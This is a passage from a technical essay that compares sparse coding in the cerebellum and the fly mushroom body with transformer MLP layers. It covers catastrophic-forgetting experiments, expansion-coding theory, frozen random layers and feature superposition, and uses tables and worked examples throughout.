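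Bricken and colleagues regard the link between Golgi cells and Top-K as one of the weakest points in the biology. An inhibitory cell receives a weighted sum of activity, which doesn't determine how many cells are firing. In a simulation where the inhibitory cells' connections all had the same strength, about 200 of 1,000 units stayed active for each of 50 handwritten digits. This is close to Top-K, but real connections vary in strength. Recordings that show dense granule cell activity are another difficulty, because SDM predicts sparse firing. Bricken and colleagues suggest that granule cells may fire more sparsely in complex tasks that need many distinct codes, but treat the question as open.

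The model also doesn't include deep cerebellar nuclei or basket cells, and it doesn't explain how Purkinje cells can learn time intervals.

### Learning images two classes at a time

Training a neural network on new data normally erases what it learned from earlier data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. If few units are active for an input, learning from it changes few units and should leave memories stored in the others intact. Bricken and colleagues tested whether an MLP built like SDM would avoid catastrophic forgetting.

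Bricken and colleagues used Split CIFAR10, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five tasks of two classes each. A network trains on the tasks in turn and never sees the earlier images again. It then has to choose among all ten classes without being told which task an image belongs to. They used a separate image network, trained beforehand and then frozen, to turn each photograph into a vector of 256 numbers. They trained the MLP on vectors from a larger collection of images, reset its output weights, and gave it 2,000 passes through each task, a large number meant to provoke forgetting. All the networks below had one hidden layer of 10,000 units.

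| Network | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU MLP | 21% |
| ReLU MLP with elastic weight consolidation | 65% |
| SDM-style MLP (K = 10) | 71% |
| FlyModel | 82% |
| SDM-style MLP with elastic weight consolidation | 86% |
| Trained on all ten classes at once (oracle) | 93% |

A network that remembered only the last two classes would score at most 20%, so the ordinary ReLU MLP retained almost nothing about earlier classes. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones, but it needs to be told when one task ends and the next begins. The SDM-style MLP did better than elastic weight consolidation without that information, and combining the two methods worked best.

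FlyModel, published in 2021, is a model of the mushroom body. Its connections into the Kenyon cells are random, sparse and fixed, and it learns only the output synapses, in a single pass through each task and without backpropagation. Bricken and colleagues point out that it amounts to a version of SDM, with the input connections as its keys. Because the keys stay fixed, new tasks can't change which cells respond to an old image. FlyModel's result suggests that, on this test, the fly's arrangement protects memories better than learned keys do. However, the model worked best when each cell received 32 of the 256 inputs, a denser sample than a real Kenyon cell takes.

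The SDM-style MLP outperforms other methods only in some conditions. With 1,000 units, it scored 70% when one unit was active for each image and 63% when ten were, compared with 67% for elastic weight consolidation alone. Trained directly on pixels with 10,000 units, it scored 42%, compared with 53% for the oracle. On a harder test with 100 classes in 50 tasks, it scored 43%, well above elastic weight consolidation's 16% but below FlyModel's 58%. On two simpler image sets, the 10,000-unit version did worse than elastic weight consolidation, scoring 53% against 67% on handwritten digits and 52% against 72% on items of clothing.

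### Removing one constraint at a time

Bricken and colleagues then removed or changed one component at a time, in a network with 1,000 units and K = 10.

| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete SDM-style MLP | 63% |
| Negative weights allowed | 57% |
| Momentum added to gradient descent | 54% |
| Top-K without subtraction | 38% |
| K at 10 from the start | 35% |
| Adam optimiser | 23% |
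| RMSProp optimiser | 20% |
| No normalisation | 20% |
| Bias terms in the hidden layer | 20% |
| Bias terms in the output layer | 20% |

Top-K provides only part of the protection against forgetting. A network with Top-K but none of the other changes scored 29%. Without normalisation, a unit can win by having a large key. If the input has length 1, a key of length 10 at 60 degrees to it has a dot product of 5, and beats a key of length 1 that points in the same direction as the input, which has a dot product of 1. Bricken and colleagues found 13 such "greedy" units, which were active in every task, so each new task overwrote what they had stored. Bias terms in the hidden layer have the same effect. In the output layer, they can bias predictions towards the classes currently being trained.

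The SDM-style version of Top-K subtracts the next highest activation from each winning unit. If four units have activations of 5, 4, 3 and 2 and K is 2, plain Top-K leaves 5 and 4, while the SDM-style version leaves 2 and 1. When many units respond about equally, the remaining activations are small and so are the weight updates. The other unusual step is to begin with every unit active and reduce K gradually. Units that never win never learn, so this lets all of them move towards the data first. Bricken and colleagues based this schedule on young neurons, which the transmitter GABA excites at first and later inhibits.

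Inactivity no longer protects a unit's weights when the optimiser keeps a record of past gradients. Momentum keeps changing the weights after the unit becomes inactive. RMSProp makes oversized updates when the unit becomes active again, because it divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, in which the newest has a weight of 1%. After a long inactive period, this average is near zero. A gradient of 0.2 then raises it to about 0.0004, so RMSProp divides the gradient by 0.02 and scales it up fiftyfold, to 10. Adam has both problems.

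The paper describes every component as necessary. That seems too strong for positive weights, which added only six points, but it is fair for normalisation and the absence of bias terms, since the network retained nothing when it lacked normalisation or had bias terms.

### What carries over to a transformer

A transformer's MLP layers have few of these features. Their keys differ in length and contain negative weights, the number of active units isn't fixed, and training usually uses Adam or a close variant. Some recent models do omit bias terms, and transformers usually normalise the layer's input vectors, but not its keys. The experiment therefore shows that a cerebellum-like MLP can retain memories, not that a transformer's MLP is cerebellum-like.

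Activity is also far sparser than in T5 or a fly's mushroom body. With K = 10, only 0.1% of the 10,000 units are active. A smaller K reduced forgetting but generally lowered accuracy on the original training task. Ordinary language model training rewards accuracy on the current text but not retention of old memories, so there is little reason to expect it to produce activity this sparse.

A low active fraction gives less protection against overwriting if different tokens activate different units. In the fifth layer of Wild and Anderson's model, for example, very few units are active for any one token, but learning from a single 512-token passage would alter about half of them.

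Perhaps the most serious obstacle is that the SDM-style MLP needs inputs that don't change during training, whereas every MLP layer in a transformer learns jointly with the layers around it. When Bricken and colleagues trained the module jointly with a deeper image network, placing it at the end or between the other layers, many units died and the network failed to retain its tasks. They believe the units couldn't adapt to inputs that changed as the rest of the network learned. With at least 250 active units, joint training did match a ReLU network's accuracy on CIFAR10 as a single task, but on the larger set of images even 2,500 active units out of 10,000 were too few.

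### Sparse memories in language models

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test in a language model. Its method doesn't derive from SDM or from biology, but it relies on the same idea. It replaces one of the 22 MLP layers in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of about a million key-value pairs. The memory has nearly 500 entries for each dimension of the residual stream, many times the expansion ratio of any cerebellum. Each token retrieves the 32 best-matching entries in each of four parallel lookups.

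They then taught the model 1,000 new facts, one at a time, and measured how much its score fell on a separate set of questions. Ordinary training of all the weights cut the score by 89%. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, cut it by 71%, and the sparse memory cut it by 11% while learning the new facts at least as well.

Sparse retrieval alone did not achieve this. The model forgot considerably more when it updated every entry it retrieved, probably because some entries serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues therefore updated only the 500 entries that each batch used most heavily relative to their use in ordinary text. They also found that plain gradient descent caused less forgetting than AdamW, a variant of Adam, which agrees with the ablations of the SDM-style MLP. Before the test, they had trained the memory jointly with the rest of the model,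 so the failure of joint training in the 2023 experiments doesn't generalize to all sparse memories.

Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced three MLP layers of an already trained model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, with untrained memories of this kind. This damaged the model's output, but further training on general instructions repaired it. When the model then learned new facts, its performance on mathematics problems held up better than with full finetuning. The best rule for choosing which entries to update depended on the dataset.

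*The Art of Not Forgetting* (Atmuri and Bhogarajula, 2026), a preprint from a small company, reports that a sparse memory with local learning rules forgot much less than a transformer with elastic weight consolidation when both modelled text byte by byte. The two systems differ in learning rule, representation and architecture, so the result can't be credited to sparseness alone.

Proposals to use SDM itself are at an earlier stage. *CALM* (2025), by Nechesov and Ruponen, is a conceptual framework for joining an SDM to a transformer. It leaves open how to encode the inputs, which Bose (2026) addresses in *Rank-Order N-of-M Codes for Sparse Distributed Memory*. Bose describes the SDM as an explicit memory for episodes, updated while the model is in use. Because this memory would be an added component, the proposal doesn't test whether the MLP layers already inside a transformer store anything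 the way Kanerva's SDM does.

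## What a wide sparse layer does for the layer that reads it

Sparse distributed memory describes how a wide layer can store items. Marr and Albus's older idea, often called expansion coding, is that if a wide nonlinear layer gives similar inputs less similar patterns of activity, a simple readout can separate them. A readout is a weighted sum of the layer's activity, sometimes followed by a threshold. Examples are a Purkinje cell's response and one entry of an MLP's output.

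### Why a readout needs the extra layer

Suppose a readout should respond when exactly one of two inputs, A or B, is active, but not when both or neither are. No weighted sum of A and B can do this. Each weight must exceed the readout's threshold so that either input alone triggers a response, and the threshold cannot be negative, or the readout would respond when neither input is active. The two weights together then also exceed the threshold, so the readout responds when both are active.

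Adding a unit C that is active only when A and B are both active lets a linear readout compute the exclusive-or of A and B. With weights of 1, 1 and −2 on A, B and C, the readout gets 0 when neither input is active, 1 when either one alone is active and 0 when both are.

Unit C adds no information, since its activity is determined by A and B. The theorist Sompolinsky makes this point in a lecture on his results with Baktash Babadi. A feedforward layer creates no new information about the input, so any benefit must come from putting the information into a form that a linear readout can use. C helps only if it is a nonlinear function of A and B, because the readout could compute a weighted sum of them without it.

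C was designed for this task, but random units can also do it if there are enough of them. In *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020), Dasgupta and Tosh studied a layer with random input weights that keeps only its most active units. They proved that a weighted sum of those units can approximate any continuous function of the input if the layer is wide enough. The required width could be enormous in practice.

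### Dimension

Theorists often measure how much a layer has spread its inputs out by the dimension of its activity. Xie and colleagues define it as

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The λs are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. This matrix measures how each pair of units varies together across inputs, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activity along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If three eigenvalues are all 2, d is 36/12 = 3. If they are 4, 1 and 1, d is 36/18 = 2, because most of the variation lies along a single direction.

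The example with A and B shows how the number behaves. Suppose that all four combinations of the two inputs are equally common.

| Layer | Eigenvalues | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25, 0.25 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 0.40, 0.25, 0.04 | 2.1 |
| One unit for each of the four combinations | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 3 |

Unit C makes the task solvable but barely raises the dimension, because C is active only when A and B both are. The readout has to rely on a direction in which the activity has a variance of only about 0.04, so a little noise would swamp the signal. In the third layer, each unit responds to only one combination, and the variance along the direction the readout needs is 0.25. This layer is also the sparsest, with one unit in four active for each input. A higher dimension lets a readout learn more arbitrary distinctions and makes them more robust, but it doesn't guarantee better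 performance on a given task.

### Sparse codes and noisy inputs

A layer that separates different smells will also separate two slightly different whiffs of the same smell. The table shows how much for a layer whose units have random weights drawn from a normal distribution and are active when their weighted input exceeds a threshold. For two input vectors of length 1, it gives the share of the units active for one vector that are also active for the other.

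| Active fraction | Unrelated inputs (dot product 0) | Related inputs (0.5) | Nearly identical inputs (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 86% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 69% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 54% |

Lowering the active fraction from 50% to 1% reduces the overlap between related inputs from 67% to 13%, which helps if the next layer should respond to them differently. It also reduces the overlap between nearly identical inputs from 86% to 54%, which is a problem when both inputs come from the same smell on two occasions.

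Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, worked out this trade-off for clustered inputs, where each cluster contains noisy versions of one stimulus. The layer has random weights and keeps a fixed share of its units active, and a readout must sort the clusters into two groups. Sompolinsky gives an example in which input noise of 0.2, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated), became about 0.6 after one expansion. Sparser layers amplified the noise more. In their class slides on the work, *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Systems*, Mao and Ryali explain that this happens because, when few units are active, the units that noise switches on or off make up a larger share of the active units.

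If a layer randomly maps 100 inputs to 1,000 units without a threshold, its activity fills only 100 dimensions. A threshold spreads the activity over all 1,000, but Sompolinsky shows that the original 100 directions keep more than their share of the variance. As a result, some stimuli are closer together than they would be in a truly random code. A sparser code reduces this excess overlap but increases the noise, so the readout makes the fewest errors when an intermediate fraction of units is active.

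Making the layer wider didn't remove the errors either. With noisy inputs, performance stopped improving beyond a certain width, which Sompolinsky says surprised them.

The results changed when the input weights reflected the structure of the data. Babadi and Sompolinsky gave each cluster its own random sparse pattern in the wide layer, and set the weights so that the centre of each cluster tended to produce its pattern:

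wᵢⱼ = Σ (activity of unit i in the cluster's pattern) × (activity of input j at the cluster's centre)

where the sum runs over all the clusters. With these weights, sparseness suppressed noise instead of amplifying it. At an active fraction of 1%, the noise almost disappeared. Performance still levelled off with width, but at a much lower error. Mao and Ryali object that the rule requires the centre of every cluster, which may be more detailed knowledge than the labels themselves. They also note that the advantage in overlap shrinks as the number of clusters grows.

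The difference between random and structured weights is larger in a stack of layers. With random weights, each layer amplified the noise from the one before, until the readout did no better than chance. With structured weights, noise below a certain level shrank towards zero as it passed through the layers, even when the first layer had increased it. Sompolinsky also found that several structured layers did better than a single infinitely wide layer trained by the same rule. So the case for fixed random weights is strongest for one layer followed directly by a readout, as in the mushroom body and the cerebellum.

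### Why a few inputs per cell are enough

According to the Simons Foundation article, Litwin-Kumar and colleagues found that a layer's dimension is highest when each neuron receives a small number of random inputs. They held the total number of connections constant, so a layer whose neurons receive more inputs has fewer neurons.

For a fixed number of connections, giving each cell more inputs means having fewer cells, whose inputs overlap more. With six connections each, the fly's 2,000 Kenyon cells use 12,000 connections. There are about 26 million ways to choose six of 54 glomeruli, so two cells rarely receive input from the same six, and on average they share fewer than one. If each cell had 50 inputs, the same 12,000 connections would supply only 240 cells. Any two would share about 46 inputs, and if the connections were all excitatory and about equally strong, the cells would respond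 almost identically.

Sparse connectivity also helps preserve information. Billings and colleagues simulated a small patch of granule layer with 176 mossy fibre rosettes and 509 granule cells, in which every cell was either on or off. They tested whether the granule cells could give distinct patterns to a billion inputs, roughly the number of separate events a small rodent experiences in a year.

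With one input per cell, the layer kept all the information, but its code was no sparser than its input. When each cell had 20 inputs and needed 75% of them active to fire, few cells fired when 30% of the mossy fibres were active, but not all input patterns could be distinguished from the layer's activity. With about three inputs per cell, the layer made the code sparser and kept the information. The best networks combined few inputs per cell with a threshold that rose with overall activity. Golgi cell inhibition might raise the threshold in a similar way.

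To test whether having few inputs hurts performance, Xie and colleagues compared granule cells that each received four excitatory inputs with cells that received input from every mossy fibre through random positive and negative weights. Once they added inhibition to balance the excitation, the two kinds of cell performed about equally well.

This depended on how the mossy fibres represented the task. If each fibre responded to a mixture of variables, such as the position and speed of a limb, four fibres gave a granule cell a varied sample of them. Performance fell sharply when each fibre responded to only one variable, because a granule cell might then get all four inputs from fibres that carry the same variable, and many cells would respond alike.

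### When denser codes work better

Most of this theoretical work used random categories, where the network has to learn which of two labels goes with each of many unrelated patterns and then recognise noisy versions of them. Xie and colleagues compared this with tasks in which the right answer changes smoothly, such as predicting where a hand will be a fraction of a second later. In both cases the input weights were random and fixed, and the model learned only the weights onto the readout.

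For random categories, the best active fraction stayed below 10% regardless of the number of patterns, amount of noise or number of variables. It was higher for smooth tasks, and rose as the target function varied more slowly. The effect was strongest when the network had few examples to learn from.

The overlap table above shows why. When half the units are active, two fairly different inputs share many active units, so what the readout learns about one strongly affects its response to the other. This helps if similar inputs need similar answers but causes mistakes if they have unrelated labels. A sparser code limits how much learning about one input affects the response to others.

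Xie and colleagues made this precise by splitting the target function into components, from slowly to quickly varying. If c is the size of a component in the target, and μ measures how strongly the layer represents that component, the expected error is

Error = C₁ Σ (c / (C₂ + μ))²

where C₁ and C₂ are the same for every component. The error from a component is small when the layer represents it strongly. Dense codes give more of their weight to slow components, and sparse codes give relatively more to fast ones.

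For example, suppose a dense layer has μ = 0.9 for a slow component and 0.1 for a fast one, a sparse layer has 0.6 and 0.4, and both have C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.1. If c² is 0.99 for the slow component and 0.01 for the fast one, the dense layer's error is 1.2 and the sparse layer's is 2.1. If c² is 0.5 for each component, the dense layer's error is 13 and the sparse layer's is 3. Which layer has the lower error depends on the task, and dimension alone can't predict it.

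They also applied the model to specific circuits. In a simulation of a two-jointed arm, the network predicted the hand's position 0.2 seconds ahead from the joint angles, their speeds and the forces on them. It did best with a much denser code than was best for learning random categories. In a model of the fly's mushroom body that sorted smells into good and bad, the best active fraction was below 10%, consistent with recordings from Kenyon cells. In weakly electric fish, a cerebellum-like structure learns to cancel the sensations caused by the fish's own electrical pulses. In a model of this structure, performance improved with activity up to a fairly high level, close to that estimated for the real cells.

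The theory could therefore explain how granule cells can be densely active during movement and still help Purkinje cells learn. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment in mice in which blocking Golgi cell inhibition made granule cell activity denser and impaired learning to blink at a signal. This result fits their prediction for discrimination tasks. They also predict that making activity sparser would impair smooth movements, but that still needs a comparable test.

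The review *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* argues that sparse codes generalise poorly, and that silent synapses and inhibitory cells could provide the fast learning and large memory usually credited to sparseness. Xie and colleagues' results support the claim about generalisation for smooth tasks but not for random categories.

### How a transformer departs from the theory

The biggest difference is in the input weights. Theories of expansion coding usually fix these at random, which is a reasonable simplification for Kenyon cells because they learn mainly at their output synapses. A transformer also trains its input weights (the keys), so it has less need for a very wide layer to supply useful combinations by chance. For example, 768 inputs form 294,528 possible pairs. If each unit in a random layer detected one pair, the layer would need hundreds of thousands of units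 to be likely to include a particular pair, whereas training can adjust a single unit to detect it.

Training also weakens the case against sparse codes in noisy conditions. With Babadi and Sompolinsky's structured weights, sparseness suppressed noise instead of adding it, and gradient descent could give an MLP similar weights. However, they didn't set their weights by gradient descent, and the inputs to an MLP aren't neat clusters around known centres. Their result shows that learned keys can change the effect of sparseness, but not that a transformer's keys do.

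The number of inputs per unit probably matters less, since full connectivity worked about as well as four inputs per cell in Xie and colleagues' model. The argument for few inputs assumes that input connections are limited, but in an MLP each output weight adds as much to the parameter count as an input weight. T5-Base's key matrix has about 2.4 million weights. Dividing them among units with four inputs each would give about 590,000 units, but every unit also needs 768 output weights, so the value matrix would grow from 2.4 million weights to about 450 million. A Purkinje cell can take input from some 200,000 granule cells, but an MLP has too many outputs for a layer that wide to be practical.

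An MLP's expansion is also modest, classically a factor of 4. Xie and colleagues note that, in earlier models with uncorrelated inputs, the dimension of the activity kept rising with width until there were around 30 granule cells per mossy fibre. If a transformer needed the expansion mainly to raise this dimension, one would expect much wider layers to help, unless trained keys make up for the missing width.

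The hidden layer's output also returns to d dimensions. Its 3,072 activations can vary in up to 3,072 directions, but the value matrix passes on at most 768 of them, and later layers lose the other 2,304 or more. Muscinelli, Xie and colleagues (2022) point out in *Optimal information routing to cerebellum-like structures* that in the brain, too, narrow pathways typically come before the expansion. A transformer is unusual in repeating the widening and the compression in every block.

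The expansion can still be useful despite the bottleneck. In the example with A and B, the value matrix could write "exactly one of A and B" into the residual stream as a new direction, and any later layer could then read it with a weighted sum. But the value matrix can keep only some of the results, and its output has to serve many later attention heads and MLPs at once. In the theory, by contrast, a Purkinje cell learns one target from a wide layer that stays fixed while the cell learns.

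Xie and colleagues assume inputs of equal length, which fits better because transformers usually normalise a token's vector before the MLP reads it, with a similar effect. But they also assume that the inputs are evenly spread over a small number of dimensions, which describes text poorly.

Some of language modelling may be more like learning random categories than like moving an arm. The capital of a country, for instance, can't be worked out from the capitals of countries with similar names. But T5's active fraction of 2.7% doesn't show that this is true of language modelling as a whole, because the optimum of below 10% comes from a model with fixed random keys, and a transformer's active fraction also depends on how training proceeds, as the tests on random data showed.

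### Transformers with frozen weights

The direct test would fix an MLP's keys at random values, train everything else, and vary the width and the active fraction. If expansion coding explains what the hidden layer does, the model should improve with width and approach the performance of a model with trained keys. Most published experiments freeze more than the keys.

*Is the Number of Trainable Parameters All That Actually Matters?* (2021) replaced decoder layers of a language model with frozen random MLPs, widening each MLP from four times to six times the size of the residual stream to keep the total number of parameters about the same. Even on the generous assumption that random weights require no compute, the models did no better than smaller models with the same number of trainable weights and no frozen ones. The paper describes the random layers as "effectively useless for pre-training".

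The experiment is evidence that random expansion adds little to a language model, but it froze the values as well as the keys. A mushroom body with frozen output synapses couldn't learn either. A later layer can't fully make up for the frozen values, because it receives the wide layer's output only after a random projection back to d dimensions.

Other results are more favourable. *Reservoir Transformers* (2020) reports good performance from transformers in which some layers kept their random starting values, and some benefit for BERT-type language models. In machine translation, *Not all parameters are born equal* (2020) found that models remained competitive with random feed-forward layers, which held up to 48% of the parameters. The trained attention layers seem to have compensated, since the paper describes attention and feed-forward layers as interchangeable for this task, though it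 says they behave differently in language modelling. The good scores in both studies show that the rest of the network can perform well with random layers, but they don't establish that the random layers are useful.

Freezing whole blocks makes it hard to separate the effect of the MLP from that of attention. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared six frozen layers from Google's trained language model Gemma with six frozen random layers of the same width. The trained layers gave lower errors at copying (0.181 against about 0.3) and addition (0.209 against 0.38). On a task based on the cellular automaton Rule 90, in which a cell's next state is on if exactly one of its two neighbours is on and off otherwise, the random network's training loss never fell below the level of guessing. A wide random layer followed by a trained readout should be able to compute that function, but the attention weights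 were also random, so the network may not have brought the two neighbours' states together.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) also trained only the embedding and unembedding, the model's first and last steps, so it can't separate the two components either.

Experiments that froze only one component suggest that trained MLPs matter most for memory. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) froze all three matrices of the gated MLPs in a Llama-style transformer, and memorisation suffered most. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) continued training a 160-million-parameter model while allowing only some weights to change. When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model with only its MLPs trainable memorised about 40 tokens of it on average, around 80% as many as when all its weights were trainable.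 When the passage appeared once in every 50,000 examples, training only the MLPs or only attention was not enough for the model to memorise it.

These findings fit a division of labor in which the MLPs store associations, but they don't show which part of the MLP stores them. An MLP would resemble a mushroom body if training mostly changed the values, but not if the keys had to change as well.

*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) links memorisation to how easily a linear readout can separate the activity. The study trained a one-layer transformer on sequences, regularly gave the model 1,000 new ones, and trained a linear classifier to identify each new sequence from the model's activations. Accuracy in the probe experiments was higher when the classifier could identify the sequences more accurately from the MLP's activations. The study also froze the attention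 weights at different points in training and then trained only the MLP, to test whether more separable input from attention helps the MLP memorise. Expansion coding is also meant to make activity linearly separable, but in this model the attention layer helps to do so, and the MLP's keys are trained.

None of these experiments freezes only the keys, and there seems to be no published test that does so in a transformer. The technique would be straightforward. *MLPs are Hebbians*, for example, inserts a frozen MLP into a small transformer and trains the attention around it, although that MLP already stores facts and so isn't random.

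The existing tests of width and Top-K are a partial substitute. T5's results with Top-K suggest that 64 active units per layer are enough for the value matrix. But Li and colleagues trained the keys in every version and measured accuracy, not the dimension of the hidden activity, d. A small set of well-chosen features would give the same accuracy as a high-dimensional code. Comparing random and trained keys at several widths, and measuring d in each, could distinguish the two explanations.

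## Sparse firing and feature superposition compared

T5 needs only about 64 active units per layer, but we can't tell from that number what the units represent. Each one might stand for a single feature, or each feature might use several units that also serve other features. The theory of feature superposition predicts this kind of sharing when a network has more features than dimensions or units. The theory depends on features occurring rarely, which is a different kind of sparsity from units being rarely active.

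### A toy model of packed features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks whose features they knew in advance. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so a feature is present on a share p = 1 − S of inputs. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild x:

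h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in h, and b holds the bias terms. Training minimises the average over inputs of

L = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network kept the m most important features, gave them directions at right angles and dropped the rest, however rare the features were. With the ReLU, the outcome depended on p. Elhage and colleagues gave one network five features of varying importance and only two dimensions:

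- When the features were dense, it kept the two most important at right angles.
- When each was present on 20% of inputs, it kept the four most important, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- When each was present on 10% of inputs, it kept all five, with directions that form a pentagon.

A network with one dimension for two equally important features shows why rarity matters. It can give the dimension to feature 1 (W = [1, 0]) and always output the average value for feature 2, or it can share the dimension (W = [1, −1]), so that h is positive for feature 1 and negative for feature 2. Sharing reconstructs the features exactly unless both are present. If their values are 0.9 and 0.4, then h is 0.5, and the network reconstructs them as 0.5 and 0, an error of 0.4 on each.

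Averaged over all inputs, dropping feature 2 costs p/3 − p²/4, and sharing costs p²/3.

| Inputs on which each feature is present | Loss if one feature is dropped | Loss if both share the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is present. Sharing a dimension between two features causes an error only when both are present, which becomes rare much faster as p falls. Sharing is better once p is below about 57%, but only with the ReLU. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that a purely linear readout of two features in one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

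With more features, the loss has a similar structure. If only one feature is present at a time, at strength 1, the loss adds up to

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum is the loss from reconstructing the present feature badly. The second is interference, the loss from false signals for absent features. A negative dot product between two directions adds no loss, because the ReLU removes it, and a negative bias can cancel a small positive one. Rarer features occur together less often, so the network can pack them more tightly. In a network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features formed opposite pairs over a wide range of p, which kept the average space per feature at half a dimension. As features became rarer still, that average shrank further.

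The vector h has no nonlinearity of its own, so it corresponds to the residual stream rather than to an MLP's hidden layer. Nothing pushes its entries towards zero, and a single feature usually makes most of them non-zero. Features can therefore be in superposition in a vector that is not sparse.

### Rare features and rarely active units

Features can be sparse and in superposition while the units that represent them are densely active. Suppose a layer has four units and each input contains one of six equally common features. Each feature sets a different one of the six possible pairs of units to 1 and leaves the other two units at 0. Each feature is present on 17% of inputs, but each unit belongs to three pairs, so it is active on half of the inputs. A readout can detect a feature by adding its two units and subtracting 1, which gives 1 for that feature and zero or less for the others.

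Suppose ten independent features are each present in half of the inputs, and a layer has 1,024 units, one for each combination of features. Only one unit, about 0.1% of the layer, is active per input, although five features are present on average. The layer has a hundred times as many units as features, so superposition is unnecessary. Like Kenyon cells, its units have mixed selectivity.

Units and features in a real network could both be sparse, but to different degrees, and Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition exploits this difference. A feature such as a mention of a little-known person may occur on fewer than one token in a million. A unit reserved for a feature present on one token in 10,000 would be idle 99.99% of the time. The average hidden unit in T5-Base is active on 2.7% of tokens, which is enough to represent about 270 such features if they rarely occur together.

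An L1 penalty on h removed superposition in the toy model but also raised the loss. Training a network towards sparse activity can therefore reduce superposition, and low activity is not a sign that a network is using it.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with a ReLU on its hidden layer, which is closer to an MLP, to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 units. The obvious method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two units per feature and would cover only 20 features. When each feature was present on 30% of inputs, every unit served a single feature. At 10%, a few units were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. A unit that responded to ten features this rare would be active on at most about 1% of inputs, so a unit can respond to many unrelated features and still be rarely active.

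### Overlap and capacity of a sparse pattern

If 3% of 3,072 hidden units are active for a token, about 92 units are active. Each unit in one random pattern has a 3% chance of being in another, so two patterns share 92 × 92 / 3,072, or about 2.8 units, on average. The number of ways to choose 92 units from 3,072 is the number of possible patterns, and its base-2 logarithm is the most information, in bits, that a pattern can carry if each unit is either on or off.

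| | MLP layer | Fly Kenyon cells |
|---|---|---|
| Units or cells | 3,072 | 2,000 |
| Active fraction | 3% | 5% |
| Active per input | about 92 | 100 |
| Expected overlap of two random patterns | 2.8 | 5 |
| Maximum information per pattern | about 590 bits | about 570 bits |

The two capacities are surprisingly close because a larger fraction of the fly's smaller layer is active. Both are upper bounds, since real patterns are not equally likely and neither layer can add information that its input lacks. Graded activations could carry more information than on/off patterns, but a readout has to tell neighbouring patterns apart, so not all patterns can be used.

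Low overlap is weak evidence of what any single unit represents. Suppose the MLP layer gives each of 30,720 features its own random set of 92 units. Any two features share fewer than three units on average, yet each unit belongs to about 920 sets. An active unit could therefore indicate any of about 920 features, and only the pattern across units identifies which one is present. Overlap is measured between two inputs across the whole layer, but a unit's monosemanticity (responding to one feature only) depends on every input that activates it.

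The inference also fails in the other direction, since a unit can be polysemantic even when the layer has enough dimensions for its features. Suppose two units represent two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both units respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so a readout can recover each feature exactly. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the overlap of feature directions and the ability to recover the features, rather than by what units respond to. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites earlier findings that noise or a sparsity penalty can also make units polysemantic by accident, even when dimensions are not scarce.

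### The hidden layer as a partial unpacking

The best argument for the analogy is that the residual stream is probably a compressed code. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network behaves like a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, starts from the same idea. If they are right, an MLP faces a problem similar to the fly's, because it receives many features mixed together in relatively few dimensions and has to separate some of them before using them.

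The pentagon shows how a wider layer can do this. Unlike the compressed code, a hidden layer with five units can have one unit for each feature, with its key along that feature's direction in two dimensions. When feature 1 is present at strength 1, the units' inputs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A ReLU alone leaves three units active. Adding a bias of −0.31 to every unit reduces the two weak responses to zero, so only the correct unit stays active, at 0.69.

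A threshold that removes mostly interference would give a hidden layer a reason to be sparse beyond the training effects that Li and colleagues identified. Thresholds and the APL neuron do something comparable in the fly. In a transformer without bias terms, the threshold would have to come from elsewhere, such as a direction in the residual stream that has the same value for every token.

The unpacking fails when certain features occur together. Features 1 and 3 lie 144 degrees apart in the pentagon, with feature 2 between them. When features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, their units each receive an input of only 0.19, which the bias removes, while feature 2's unit receives 0.62. The output therefore represents feature 2 instead of features 1 and 3. An expansion layer can separate only inputs that remain distinct after compression, so the packing depends on such pairs rarely occurring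 together.

### Differences that the analogy hides

Superposition assumes a list of features to recover, which is hard to write for the mushroom body. If the features are the signals from the fly's 50 or so glomeruli, there are far fewer features than Kenyon cells, so the layer has no superposition, even though nearly every cell combines several glomeruli. If every odour is a feature, the list has no natural end, because most natural odours are mixtures. In any case, the output neurons can learn different responses to different odours without such a list, provided the Kenyon cells' firing patterns differ enough.

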